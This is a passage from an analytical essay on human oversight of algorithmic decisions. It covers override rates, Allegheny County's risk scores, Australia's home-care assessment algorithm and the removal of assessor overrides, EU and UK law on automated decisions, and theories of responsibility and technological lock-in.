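The cases took place under time limits, but Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's 2026 experiments on "cognitive surrender" suggest that wrong AI answers can also mislead people who could easily work out the right ones. Shaw and Nave gave more than 1,300 people short reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

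The planted errors in these experiments are far more frequent than those a working system would make, and most participants have little at stake and no experience with the particular system. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so the results may overstate how closely reviewers pay attention in practice. They may also underestimate experienced reviewers, who know what an unusual case looks like.

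### What an override rate can't tell

From 2014, Poland's job centers used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to official figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks had little time, and some feared that their superiors would ask questions. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way it was set up in law.

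The fact that clerks changed only 0.6% of the profiles doesn't prove that they rubber-stamped the results, though critics of automated decisions often cite it as proof. The clerks probably did rubber-stamp them, judging by the evidence about their working conditions. But the rate would be the same if 0.6% of the profiles were wrong and the clerks changed exactly those. It also excludes cases where a clerk disagreed with a profile and got a different one by changing an answer in the questionnaire.

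Take three invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases with the same program, which gets 50 of them wrong.

| | Correct overrides (program was wrong) | Incorrect overrides (program was right) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 36 | 4 | 4% | 18 |
| Office B | 2 | 38 | 4% | 86 |
| Office C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

The number of errors left after review is the program's errors, minus the correct overrides, plus the incorrect ones. For Office A that is 50 − 36 + 4 = 18. Offices A and B have the same override rate, but review reduces errors by almost two-thirds in A and increases them in B. Office C has no overrides, possibly because its reviewers are lazy, frightened or forbidden to act.

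To fill in such a table, an organization has to know which results were wrong. Airports can do this for baggage screeners because their X-ray machines occasionally insert a false image of a weapon and record whether the screener notices. Few agencies do anything similar with benefit claims, although it would not be difficult.

### When reviewers catch the errors

A software fault once produced the equivalent of that test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. For some time the system miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low without being told. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them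 with the ones workers had seen.

The workers changed their decisions after the score arrived, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where an investigation was the default and skipping it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers had heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They had also made these decisions before the score was introduced, so their skill had not had time to fade. A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that following the score alone would have sent Black children's cases to investigation 20 percentage points more often than white children's. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

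This is the best evidence that a human reviewer can be worth having, and it comes from real, high-stakes cases. But it covers only one county, and the comparison is between the score shown and the score intended, because nobody can know for certain which children would have come to harm without an investigation.

Judges have more independence than almost any other reviewer, but their record is less encouraging. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though their use of the scores seems to have declined over time. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Those overrides were bad if the aim is to prevent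 crime, but many were good if a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, as judges have long assumed. My table of three offices can't show this kind of disagreement because I assumed in making it that everyone agrees what a wrong result is.

Other overrides are harder to defend. In an earlier study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured individual judges in another bail system and found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

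The bank supervisors who distrust overrides are partly right, but banning overrides would also stop the one judge in ten who improves on the algorithm. It seems better to find out who these judges are and what they look at.

### An assessor who may not change the result

Australia has done the opposite with home care for older people. Its Support at Home program, which started on 1 November 2025, pays for services at eight levels of funding. An assessor questions the applicant, which can take three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then calculates the level based on what the applicant can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and any complications that make their case harder than similar ones. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision.

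The government had a reasonable motive. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry people with similar needs got very different results under the old program, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of packages were approved at level four in 2024–25, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions.

Development of the system began in 2020. In a small trial in 2022, with actors playing the applicants, assessors could still override its result. A larger trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data in a report released under freedom of information law (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). They understood that further tests would help settle how far a person kept final responsibility for funding. They thought it prudent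 to run such a system for a time without letting it determine funding directly, and said it was outside their scope to assess whether it would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

Officials told the Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was "made by government" in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, but they did not name a minister. Assessors don't seem to have known about the change. According to HelloCare (2025), the department's May 2025 guide still stated that they could accept or adjust the tool's results.

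The department reversed that guidance in a new edition of its assessment manual, announced on 31 October 2025, the day before the program started. Assessors could use the override to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or a place in a residential home, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. In talking points prepared for phone calls to the assessment organizations, officials wrote that the result for ongoing home support "must be accepted by the assessor".

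The override button stayed in the software, which prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides and, as part of managing contracts, to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach". An assessor who used the button for the wrong purpose would lack legal authority and might also cause trouble for her employer.

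The legal argument was that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow the assessor to choose a different level. But in an internal email that October, an official noted that the Rules spell out only the first two layers of the algorithm. They omit the regression equations for the third, which deals with complications. The assessor must therefore accept a result that she could not fully work out from the law.

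At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an official at the department, called the role a check and balance to make sure that assessors had filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. Assessors can also write notes about things the questions miss. These notes help with drawing up a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them.

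This is an unusual way for oversight to fail. The assessor has enough time, and she has met the applicant or, in the roughly 24% of assessments done by phone, spoken to her. She may know exactly why the result is wrong, but she isn't allowed to act on that knowledge.

Applicants can ask for a review within 28 days. HelloCare (2026) reports 989 requests from the program's start to June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Some of that increase may come from the new program rather than the algorithm. The Aged Care Guide reports that 92 decisions were affirmed and 132 were varied or set aside, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or altered. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, so this percentage is a poor guide to the tool's overall error rate.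 Officials had earlier told the Senate that only 24 of 181 finished reviews led to changes.

Politicians tried to restore the override. The Senate passed a bill by the opposition's Anne Ruston, although the governing Labor party opposed it, and in July 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism, as Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Labor later moved to shut down debate on the bill, according to Aged Care Insite. The department meanwhile announced a function for editing completed assessments, which was labelled a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

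In a report released on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). One was to give people plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to publish the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

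The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. It therefore gives much stronger support to the complaint that nobody can correct a bad result than to the claim, common among critics, that bad results are frequent.

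The Ombudsman recommended a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review process for exceptional circumstances is expected to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

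The planned route may help people whose cases are clearly unusual, but it won't help a woman at level 3 much if her assessor thinks she belongs at level 4, unless the government defines "exceptional" broadly.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

European law might not have prevented this. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes, so a legislature could authorize a rule like Australia's if it added suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

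Limiting a rule to "solely" automated decisions gives an organization a reason to add a person who signs them. European data protection authorities partly closed that gap in guidance adopted in 2018. Under the guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Under the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a credit score counts as the decision itself when lenders draw strongly on it. A company therefore can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by passing its output to somebody else who almost always follows it. But whether the ruling applies depends on how much weight the bank gives the score, and the refusals alone don't show whether a bank checks each file carefully and agrees with the score or never opens a file.

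Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly calls for making them aware of automation bias. Organizations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover most of the four conditions, but they don't specify how much time a reviewer gets per case. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

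Awareness is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and followed the planted errors anyway.

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions while defining more clearly what counts as one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026, lets organizations make most significant decisions automatically without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can define meaningful involvement further by regulation, so it could strengthen or weaken the protection without a new act.

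From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, with personal information. An older person could learn from such a policy that an algorithm set her funding, but the requirement would give her no new right to have somebody change it.

### Ben Green's objection

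*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by University of Michigan researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Green thinks most of them start from a mistake, because the evidence shows that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. His more serious criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who never had a realistic chance of preventing it.

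Britain's benefits department gives his second point some support. It responded to disparities in its fraud model by saying that staff make the decisions. That is a good answer if the staff correct the disparities, but the department would need to show that they do.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

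The Allegheny call workers count against Green's first point, because they did catch errors, under conditions that other agencies could copy. Green can rightly answer that one success is no reason to presume success elsewhere. But the call workers' success means that the failures come partly from how agencies set up the work, which agencies can change.

Others object that a human reviewer is there for more than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, lists other purposes, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility, or treating the person affected with dignity. Reuben Binns argues along related lines that individual justice requires somebody who can notice that a person's case is different, because a model can treat her only as a member of a group with similar data. An applicant may reasonably want to explain herself to a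 person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But she gains little from the conversation if the person listening has no power to change anything, as the older Australians complained.

Green's proposal is also hard to put into practice, because an agency can't easily collect evidence about reviewers until it has a system for them to review. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check came closest to solving this problem, because the city could still reject the system.

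## Whether anyone chose to hand over control

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision before they adopt one. Few organizations in the five fields did anything similar, and Amsterdam is the main exception. But people in every field made other choices and left records of them. The table shows the recorded choice in each field closest to an explicit decision to delegate.

| Field | Closest recorded choice | Who made it | Stated purpose | Did it mention removing human judgment? | Did those affected have a say? |
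|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Letter to lenders on credit scores, 1995 | Freddie Mac's head of risk management | Predicting defaults better | Only to deny it: underwriters were "still responsible" | Borrowers had none |
| Stock trading | Regulation NMS, 2005 | SEC | Protecting the best available price | Partly: a protected quote had to respond automatically, but floor traders could stay | Yes, the SEC published a proposal and took comments |
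| Social media feeds | Ranked feed as the default, 2016 | Twitter | Showing people the tweets they were likeliest to care about | Yes, though software replaced time order, not an editor | Only by opting out |
| Pricing | Auto-accept limits for rents | Individual landlords, coached by RealPage | Few landlords' reasons are public | Yes, for changes within the limits | Tenants had none |
| Welfare enforcement | Approval of Robodebt, 2015 | Australian cabinet committee | Protecting the integrity of payments and saving $1.1 billion | No, the proposal denied any change in how officials assessed income | Recipients had none |

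Twitter's switch and a landlord's written approval of auto-accept limits both meet the definition of an explicit decision to delegate. Regulation NMS nearly meets it. Freddie Mac's letter and the Robodebt approval do not meet it, because the letter formally left underwriters in charge and the cabinet proposal hid the change.

The Australian government made a clearer choice to hand over control when it removed the override from home-care assessments, a case not included in the table, though officials did not name the minister who made the decision.

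Most of the people affected had no say, partly because they didn't know there was anything to object to. According to Poon, American borrowers found out about their credit scores when mortgage brokers began citing a weak score as the reason for a rejection. Consumer advocates protested, and in 2000, five years after Freddie Mac's letter, California's legislature gave borrowers the right to know their scores. Fair Isaac then set up a website that sold people their own scores.

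### Three meanings of "nobody decided"

Someone who says nobody decided to hand over control may mean that nobody decided anything, that nobody chose the overall result, or that people did decide but hid or never examined what they were delegating.

The table rules out the idea that nobody decided anything. Whether anybody decided the overall result depends on the field.

In credit, nobody at Freddie Mac set out in 1995 to make a score of 660 the dividing line between two kinds of borrower. A rating agency, software developers and many lenders also helped make it one. But the government played a larger part than Freddie Mac's letter suggests. Bhide (2017) argues that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on credit scores, and that this helped the market in securities made from mortgages and other consumer loans grow so large. He doubts that a general European dislike of financial markets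 fully explains why Europe lags so far behind in these securities, because it lags much less in new share offerings. Even so, the government's encouragement of credit scores did not amount to a decision about how the industry would use them.

In stock trading, it is largely true that nobody chose the overall result. The SEC wrote the main rules, but it did not aim for a market in which software trades in millionths of a second.

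When Facebook's executives changed the feed's ranking in January 2018, they did not choose to make the feed angrier. By April 2019, the company's researchers had reported that political parties were changing their posts to suit the new ranking. Keeping the ranking weights after that was a decision to accept at least the effects the researchers had described.

The pricing cases differ on whether anyone chose the outcome. Neither bookseller chose a price of $23 million, and no single gas station can raise margins across a town. But RealPage trained its staff to get landlords to accept as many of its recommendations as possible. Each landlord decided only about its own buildings, while RealPage was pursuing something close to the overall result.

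The claim that no one explicitly decided to delegate is false for Robodebt. The officials closest to the scheme knew they lacked the staff to check the cases and knew what they would use instead. The claim is closer to the truth for the Dutch childcare affair, in which Parliament, the tax office and the courts each caused part of the harm.

Robodebt is also the best example of people concealing or failing to examine what they were delegating. An official concealed the use of averaging, and a busy committee approved the scheme without discovering the problem. Asking ministers to read more carefully would not have helped against the concealment, because the central change was denied in the document.

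RealPage's advisors used a milder version of the same technique when they started reluctant landlords on auto-accept limits of 0%.

### Sleepwalking

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave one of the best-known accounts of technical change that nobody chose. He retells Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. A schoolteacher had brought one to the area for fishing trips. The herders saw that the machines would let them round up their reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals.

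The reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile and had to give up herding, and a community that had been nearly equal soon divided into rich and poor. The Skolts had deliberately chosen the snowmobile, but they had not chosen or intended these effects.

Winner calls this kind of change technological drift. He adds that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent them. This describes several of these histories well. Facebook's weights had no safeguard against insults, and the booksellers' programs had none against absurd prices.

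He also explains why the people affected rarely have a say. In the standard picture of democratic politics, people who see a threat to their interests organize and bargain. When a technology changes their lives before they notice, they organize too late and can only ask for compensation. Welfare recipients in Australia and tenants in the United States both ended up asking for compensation.

Winner's later book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) calls the public's attitude "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. In *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the 2020 edition, Loeb points out that Winner does not accept sleepwalking as an excuse. Winner thinks that everyone in a society shares responsibility for how technology reshapes it.

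The idea that institutions gave up control without noticing fits credit and stock trading well, because each step looked like a small repair. It does not fit Robodebt, where policy staff at Social Services objected in writing. Holding everyone responsible for a fault also creates a problem, because no particular person then has to fix it.

### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort what responsibility means. He would ask whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted freely and knew what she was doing.

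*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) shows that investigators can more easily trace an outcome to individuals if they describe it narrowly. Particular people skipped particular safety precautions before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, even if perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage. Similarly, one person deleted the references to averaging from the plan, although no one person wrongly charged hundreds of thousands of Australians.

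Inquiries don't always look for the people responsible. Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals and for blaming, among other things, a "failure of imagination". Reformers can't tell from that whose job to redesign. The Australian inquiries did better because they established who had known what and when.

Thompson also observes that people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. With Robodebt, policy staff at Social Services knew about the defect, but the cabinet committee had the power to fix it. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor how an organization is set up and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone will know who should have acted if the organization fails again.

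This is a good remedy within one department, but it is harder to apply when the decisions are spread across competing companies, as in mortgages or gasoline, because no company can appoint an overseer for the others. A regulator can oversee them all, but the SEC already had that role in stock trading and still did not foresee where its rules would lead.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that "many hands" can describe. In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility looks fragmented in most of these histories. Freddie Mac is responsible for introducing the 660 line, Standard & Poor's for promoting the scores among private investors, and each lender for what it charged people below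 the line. Voids seem rare. The case of the book about flies might be one, except that both sellers could have set a maximum price.

### Questions that never came up

People can also lose the chance to decide because a question never reaches anyone who could answer it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, call this nondecision-making, which occurs when a community's values, procedures and balance of power keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. Their example comes from a study of a small American town they call Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values dominated the town and that its leaders settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and nobody ever ruled against them.

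Facebook's chief executive made a deliberate choice when he agreed to a fix only if it did not hurt the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric, which is different from never considering the question.

Bachrach and Baratz answer the objection that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. They say an investigator can observe the suppressed grievance and whatever suppresses it. Both left traces in Robodebt, where a director put a question for the lawyers on hold and the department never passed on tribunal rulings.

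Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objects that the concept of a nondecision lumps together issues that somebody secretly suppresses and issues that a general bias keeps out of sight. The criticism is fair. Officials suppressed the legal question about Robodebt, but nobody seems to have suppressed the question of whether software should replace the specialists on the stock exchange. The SEC was working on prices and competition, and that question fell under neither. An inquiry with access to emails can find suppressed issues, but to find those hidden by a general bias, someone has to ask what the official debate left out.

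### Drift, layering and conversion

Small changes are easy to dismiss one at a time. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a book on how economic institutions change, Streeck and Thelen argue that the leading theories understate how much has changed or treat every change as a minor adjustment that keeps an existing system going. They distinguish several ways an institution can change gradually and still end up very different.

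Layering means adding a new arrangement beside an old one, which loses importance as the new one grows. Electronic trading venues reduced the role of the New York Stock Exchange floor in this way. Conversion means putting an existing rule or tool to a new use, as Robodebt did when it turned averaging from a last resort into the default.

Drift, in the narrower sense, occurs when people leave a rule as it is while changing conditions alter its effect. For example, a requirement that a doctor sign each rejected insurance claim has little effect once software has reduced the doctor's work to about a second per claim.

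These categories help explain why so few documents mention delegation. Someone who converts an old rule or adds a layer beside it doesn't have to repeal anything, and repeal is often the point at which an organization has to explain itself. But Béland and Powell object that the concepts often describe gradual change without explaining it. The savings estimate explains why officials converted averaging, which the label "conversion" doesn't.

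### Policy written in code

Programmers may also change a rule when they turn it into software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that US agencies were in effect giving programmers wide power to make policy. According to a commentary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, laws leave large gaps in how officials should carry them out, and programmers without guidance fill those gaps. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment on it, but the public doesn't get to comment on changes that programmers make in code.

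Courts are poorly equipped to catch the result. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, a judge decides whether a person is entitled to an extra safeguard by weighing its cost against how much it would reduce mistakes and how much is at stake. Citron objects that working out how a program reaches its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to examine a program, and a claimant has $3,000 at stake. The examination looks far too expensive for her case alone, but if the same fault affects 10,000 people, it costs $20 per person.

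Michigan's unemployment system fits Citron's theory well, because the program treated silence as evidence of intent. The Australian home-care algorithm also fits well, because the published rules leave out some of its equations. Robodebt fits less well than people often assume, since managers chose averaging and the software carried out their instructions.

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), Citron and Ryan Calo report that programmers who put wrong rules into benefit systems did so more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Public comment on the code might catch such mistakes, but it would do less about consequences nobody has thought of. Regulation NMS went through public comment, and its effects still surprised the SEC.

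### The owners

The strongest objection to all these theories is that they overcomplicate a simple transfer of control. On this view, control passed from clerks, brokers and caseworkers to the firms, vendors and ministries that own the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. The owners say "the algorithm decided" as an excuse when they would rather not defend their decisions.

Poon supplies some of the best evidence that people made deliberate choices. She writes that the change in mortgage finance grew out of efforts by managers at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae to control how lenders assessed borrowers, not out of the managers' "inaction or inattention." Facebook's executives likewise chose the goal of the feed, and Australia's Department of Human Services chose to stop checking. Even Winner, who wrote so much about technological sleepwalking, describes a nineteenth-century factory that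 brought in machines to break its workers' union, although the machines did not make its products better or cheaper.

The objection also explains who gained. If no one had directed these changes, some should have favored tenants and welfare recipients, but in rent setting and welfare nearly every step strengthened the organization that ran the software. Trading is a partial exception, because the specialists lost their position despite their power, and small investors got better prices.

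The owners of these algorithms rarely claimed that the software had made the decisions. SCHUFA said that its customers made them, RealPage said that landlords did, and Britain's benefits department said that its staff did. Pointing to people who act after the software is a better excuse than blaming a machine, because it sounds like a promise of human control.

Someone can own a system and set its goal without being able to foresee, explain or stop what it does in a particular case. Freddie Mac meant its 660 credit-score cutoff to be flexible but could not keep it flexible once other companies had adopted it. Knight Capital could not quickly stop its own servers, though this is a weaker example because the firm could have prepared a shutdown procedure. Lack of control is a much better excuse for an owner if ordinary care would not have prevented it.

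### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a learning machine changes its own behavior in use, so eventually neither can predict it, however careful they are, and Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unjust. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

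Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that people choose whether to allow a responsibility gap of this kind. They decide what to demand of those who build and sell machines, and they could insist that anyone who releases an unpredictable machine be held responsible for what it does. The law already does something similar with dangerous animals, requiring a tiger's keeper to pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. Matthias could correctly answer that paying for harm is different from deserving blame, but many victims would settle for the payment and an explanation.

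Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there is a responsibility gap. He argued that holding people responsible includes asking them to explain themselves and put things right, and that neither requires them to have predicted the harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued the same year that there are several gaps. Besides the gap in blame, they describe one in public accountability, which arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who use a system. That can happen with very simple software, as Robodebt's unexplained debt notices show.

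Matthias's argument covers little of this history because it concerns machines that learn. Robodebt used simple division, and the code that ruined Knight Capital did not learn either. Anyone who understood these programs could have predicted what they would do, so their owners cannot use the responsibility gap as an excuse.

Facebook can more plausibly say that it didn't foresee the effects of its algorithms, since it used models that learn, and it would have been hard to predict in 2018 how a political party in Poland would react. But it could no longer claim ignorance once its own researchers had reported the problem.

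The German gas stations may be the closest match. If their pricing programs did learn not to undercut each other, no manager told them to. A manager would have seen only that her margins rose over about a year, and would have had little reason to ask why.

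## Why the changes were hard to undo

A gas station manager who asked why her margins had risen could switch off her pricing program the same afternoon. Most attempts to reverse such a change are harder. People may want to switch a system off and leave its work undone, replace it with another algorithm, or return the decision to people. The table ranks the five fields by how hard each option is, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), based on rough judgment.

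| Field | Switching off | Replacing | Returning to people | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 4: lenders must supply a score with nearly every mortgage they sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 5: admitting one competing score took eight years | 3: underwriters remain, but mostly see doubtful files | Partial replacement |
| Stock trading | 5: exchanges can halt trading for minutes, not for good | 4: traders won't move to batch auctions until others do | 4: people are far too slow for the present market | Adjustments, such as halts and short delays |
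| Social media feeds | 3: time order works, but companies expect to lose engagement | 1: a company can change its own ranking at will | 5: no staff of editors ever arranged these feeds | Frequent replacement, and an off switch for some users |
| Pricing | 2: any seller can stop, but its competitors carry on | 2: landlords are already changing programs | 2: managers can set prices, but react more slowly | Replacement |
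| Welfare enforcement | 1: a minister or alderman can end a scheme | 3: a new model needs testing and may fail | 1: caseworkers still know the work in many places | Switching off, and some return to people |

Replacement is the most common outcome. Only welfare agencies have clearly handed decisions back to people. Amsterdam kept its caseworkers, and since Robodebt ended, Australian officials have needed more than tax data to establish a debt. Welfare went back the furthest, although the people subject to its decisions had the least power, because a welfare agency has no competitors and loses no business by becoming slower, and because the courts could compare what it did with what the law allowed.

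### When everyone waits for everyone else

The best-known explanation of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper whose final version appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. In his model, users arrive one at a time and choose whichever of two technologies pays them more at that moment. Each technology pays better the more people have already chosen it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an economic historian's survey of the subject, reprints a payoff table of Arthur's that fits two simple formulas:

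A pays 10 + 0.1n

B pays 4 + 0.3n

where n is the number of earlier users of that technology. The first user can have 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so the second user chooses A as well, and so does everyone after her. The 91st user gets 19 from A. If the first 90 had chosen B, she could have had 31, but since nobody uses B it would pay her only 4. She chooses A, and she is right to.

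Escape costs more the longer it is delayed. Suppose a government pays newcomers just enough to choose B. It has to cover a gap of 6 for the first user and a little less for each one after that. Once 20 people use B, it needs no more subsidy, and the government has spent 63. If the government waits until 90 people use A, the gap starts at 15, and closing it takes 50 users and costs about 383. A subsidy of 5 per user would fail in both cases, which is why Arthur thought that small taxes and subsidies could not undo a lock-in.

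Arthur's main version adds chance by having users arrive in random order, half of them preferring technology A and half preferring B. Suppose each user values her favorite 2 points more than the other, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Under the condition in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, even users who prefer the other technology choose the leading one once its lead exceeds 2 / 0.1, or 20 users. A lead of 10, which can easily arise at random, gives a technology about a three in four chance of taking the whole market.

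Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often stay with a technology that people know to be worse and could afford to leave. They argue that if users can see how each technology's benefits change as more people adopt it, they will expect each other to choose the better one, and it will win from the start. If users can't see this, the owner of the better technology can sell it below cost to early users and earn the money back later. Their example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which recorded for longer, overtook it within months of going on sale there in 1977.

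They also dispute the most famous story of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert notes that, in the studies they cite, the rival Dvorak layout is at most 2% to 6% more efficient, too little to justify retraining every typist. He responds to their general argument by saying that in most of the disputed cases nobody could foresee the payoffs, so nobody knew which technology to promote.

Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a system can be hard to leave simply because leaving isn't worth the cost. But their remedy requires the owner of the better product to be free to sell it. Even if VantageScore's developer had given its score away, lenders could not have used it for mortgages they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until the two companies and their regulator allowed it. This purchasing rule kept the market from changing at least as much as users' habits did.

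Stock trading is closer to Arthur's model, because traders want to be where other traders are. Pricing fits the model badly, because if fast software keeps gasoline prices high, the sellers profit and only their customers want them to stop.

### Two hundred reviewers

Suppose an agency's software reviews one million cases a year, and a person would need 20 minutes for each. The work comes to

1,000,000 × 20 / 60 ≈ 333,000 hours

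A full-time employee works perhaps 1,650 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so the agency would need about 200 reviewers. At $80,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $16 million a year. That sum would appear in the agency's budget, while most of the benefit would go to people spared a wrong letter. The agency could manage with 30 reviewers if each case took three minutes, but their oversight would again be nominal.

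A high volume of cases is a weaker reason to keep the software when the software created that volume. Australia's benefits department planned its huge increase in reviews only when it expected them to cost very little. An agency like that can go back to human reviewers if it reviews fewer cases.

A bank can't simply switch off its lending algorithm, because every applicant still needs an answer. Replacing a feed's algorithm with people would be even harder. If editors spent one minute a day on each of Facebook's nearly three billion users, the company would need more than six million editors working eight-hour days.

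### Skills without practice

The agency would also have to find 200 people who knew how to do the job. Nobody seems to have measured how well loan officers or caseworkers judge files after years of working with scores, so the best evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

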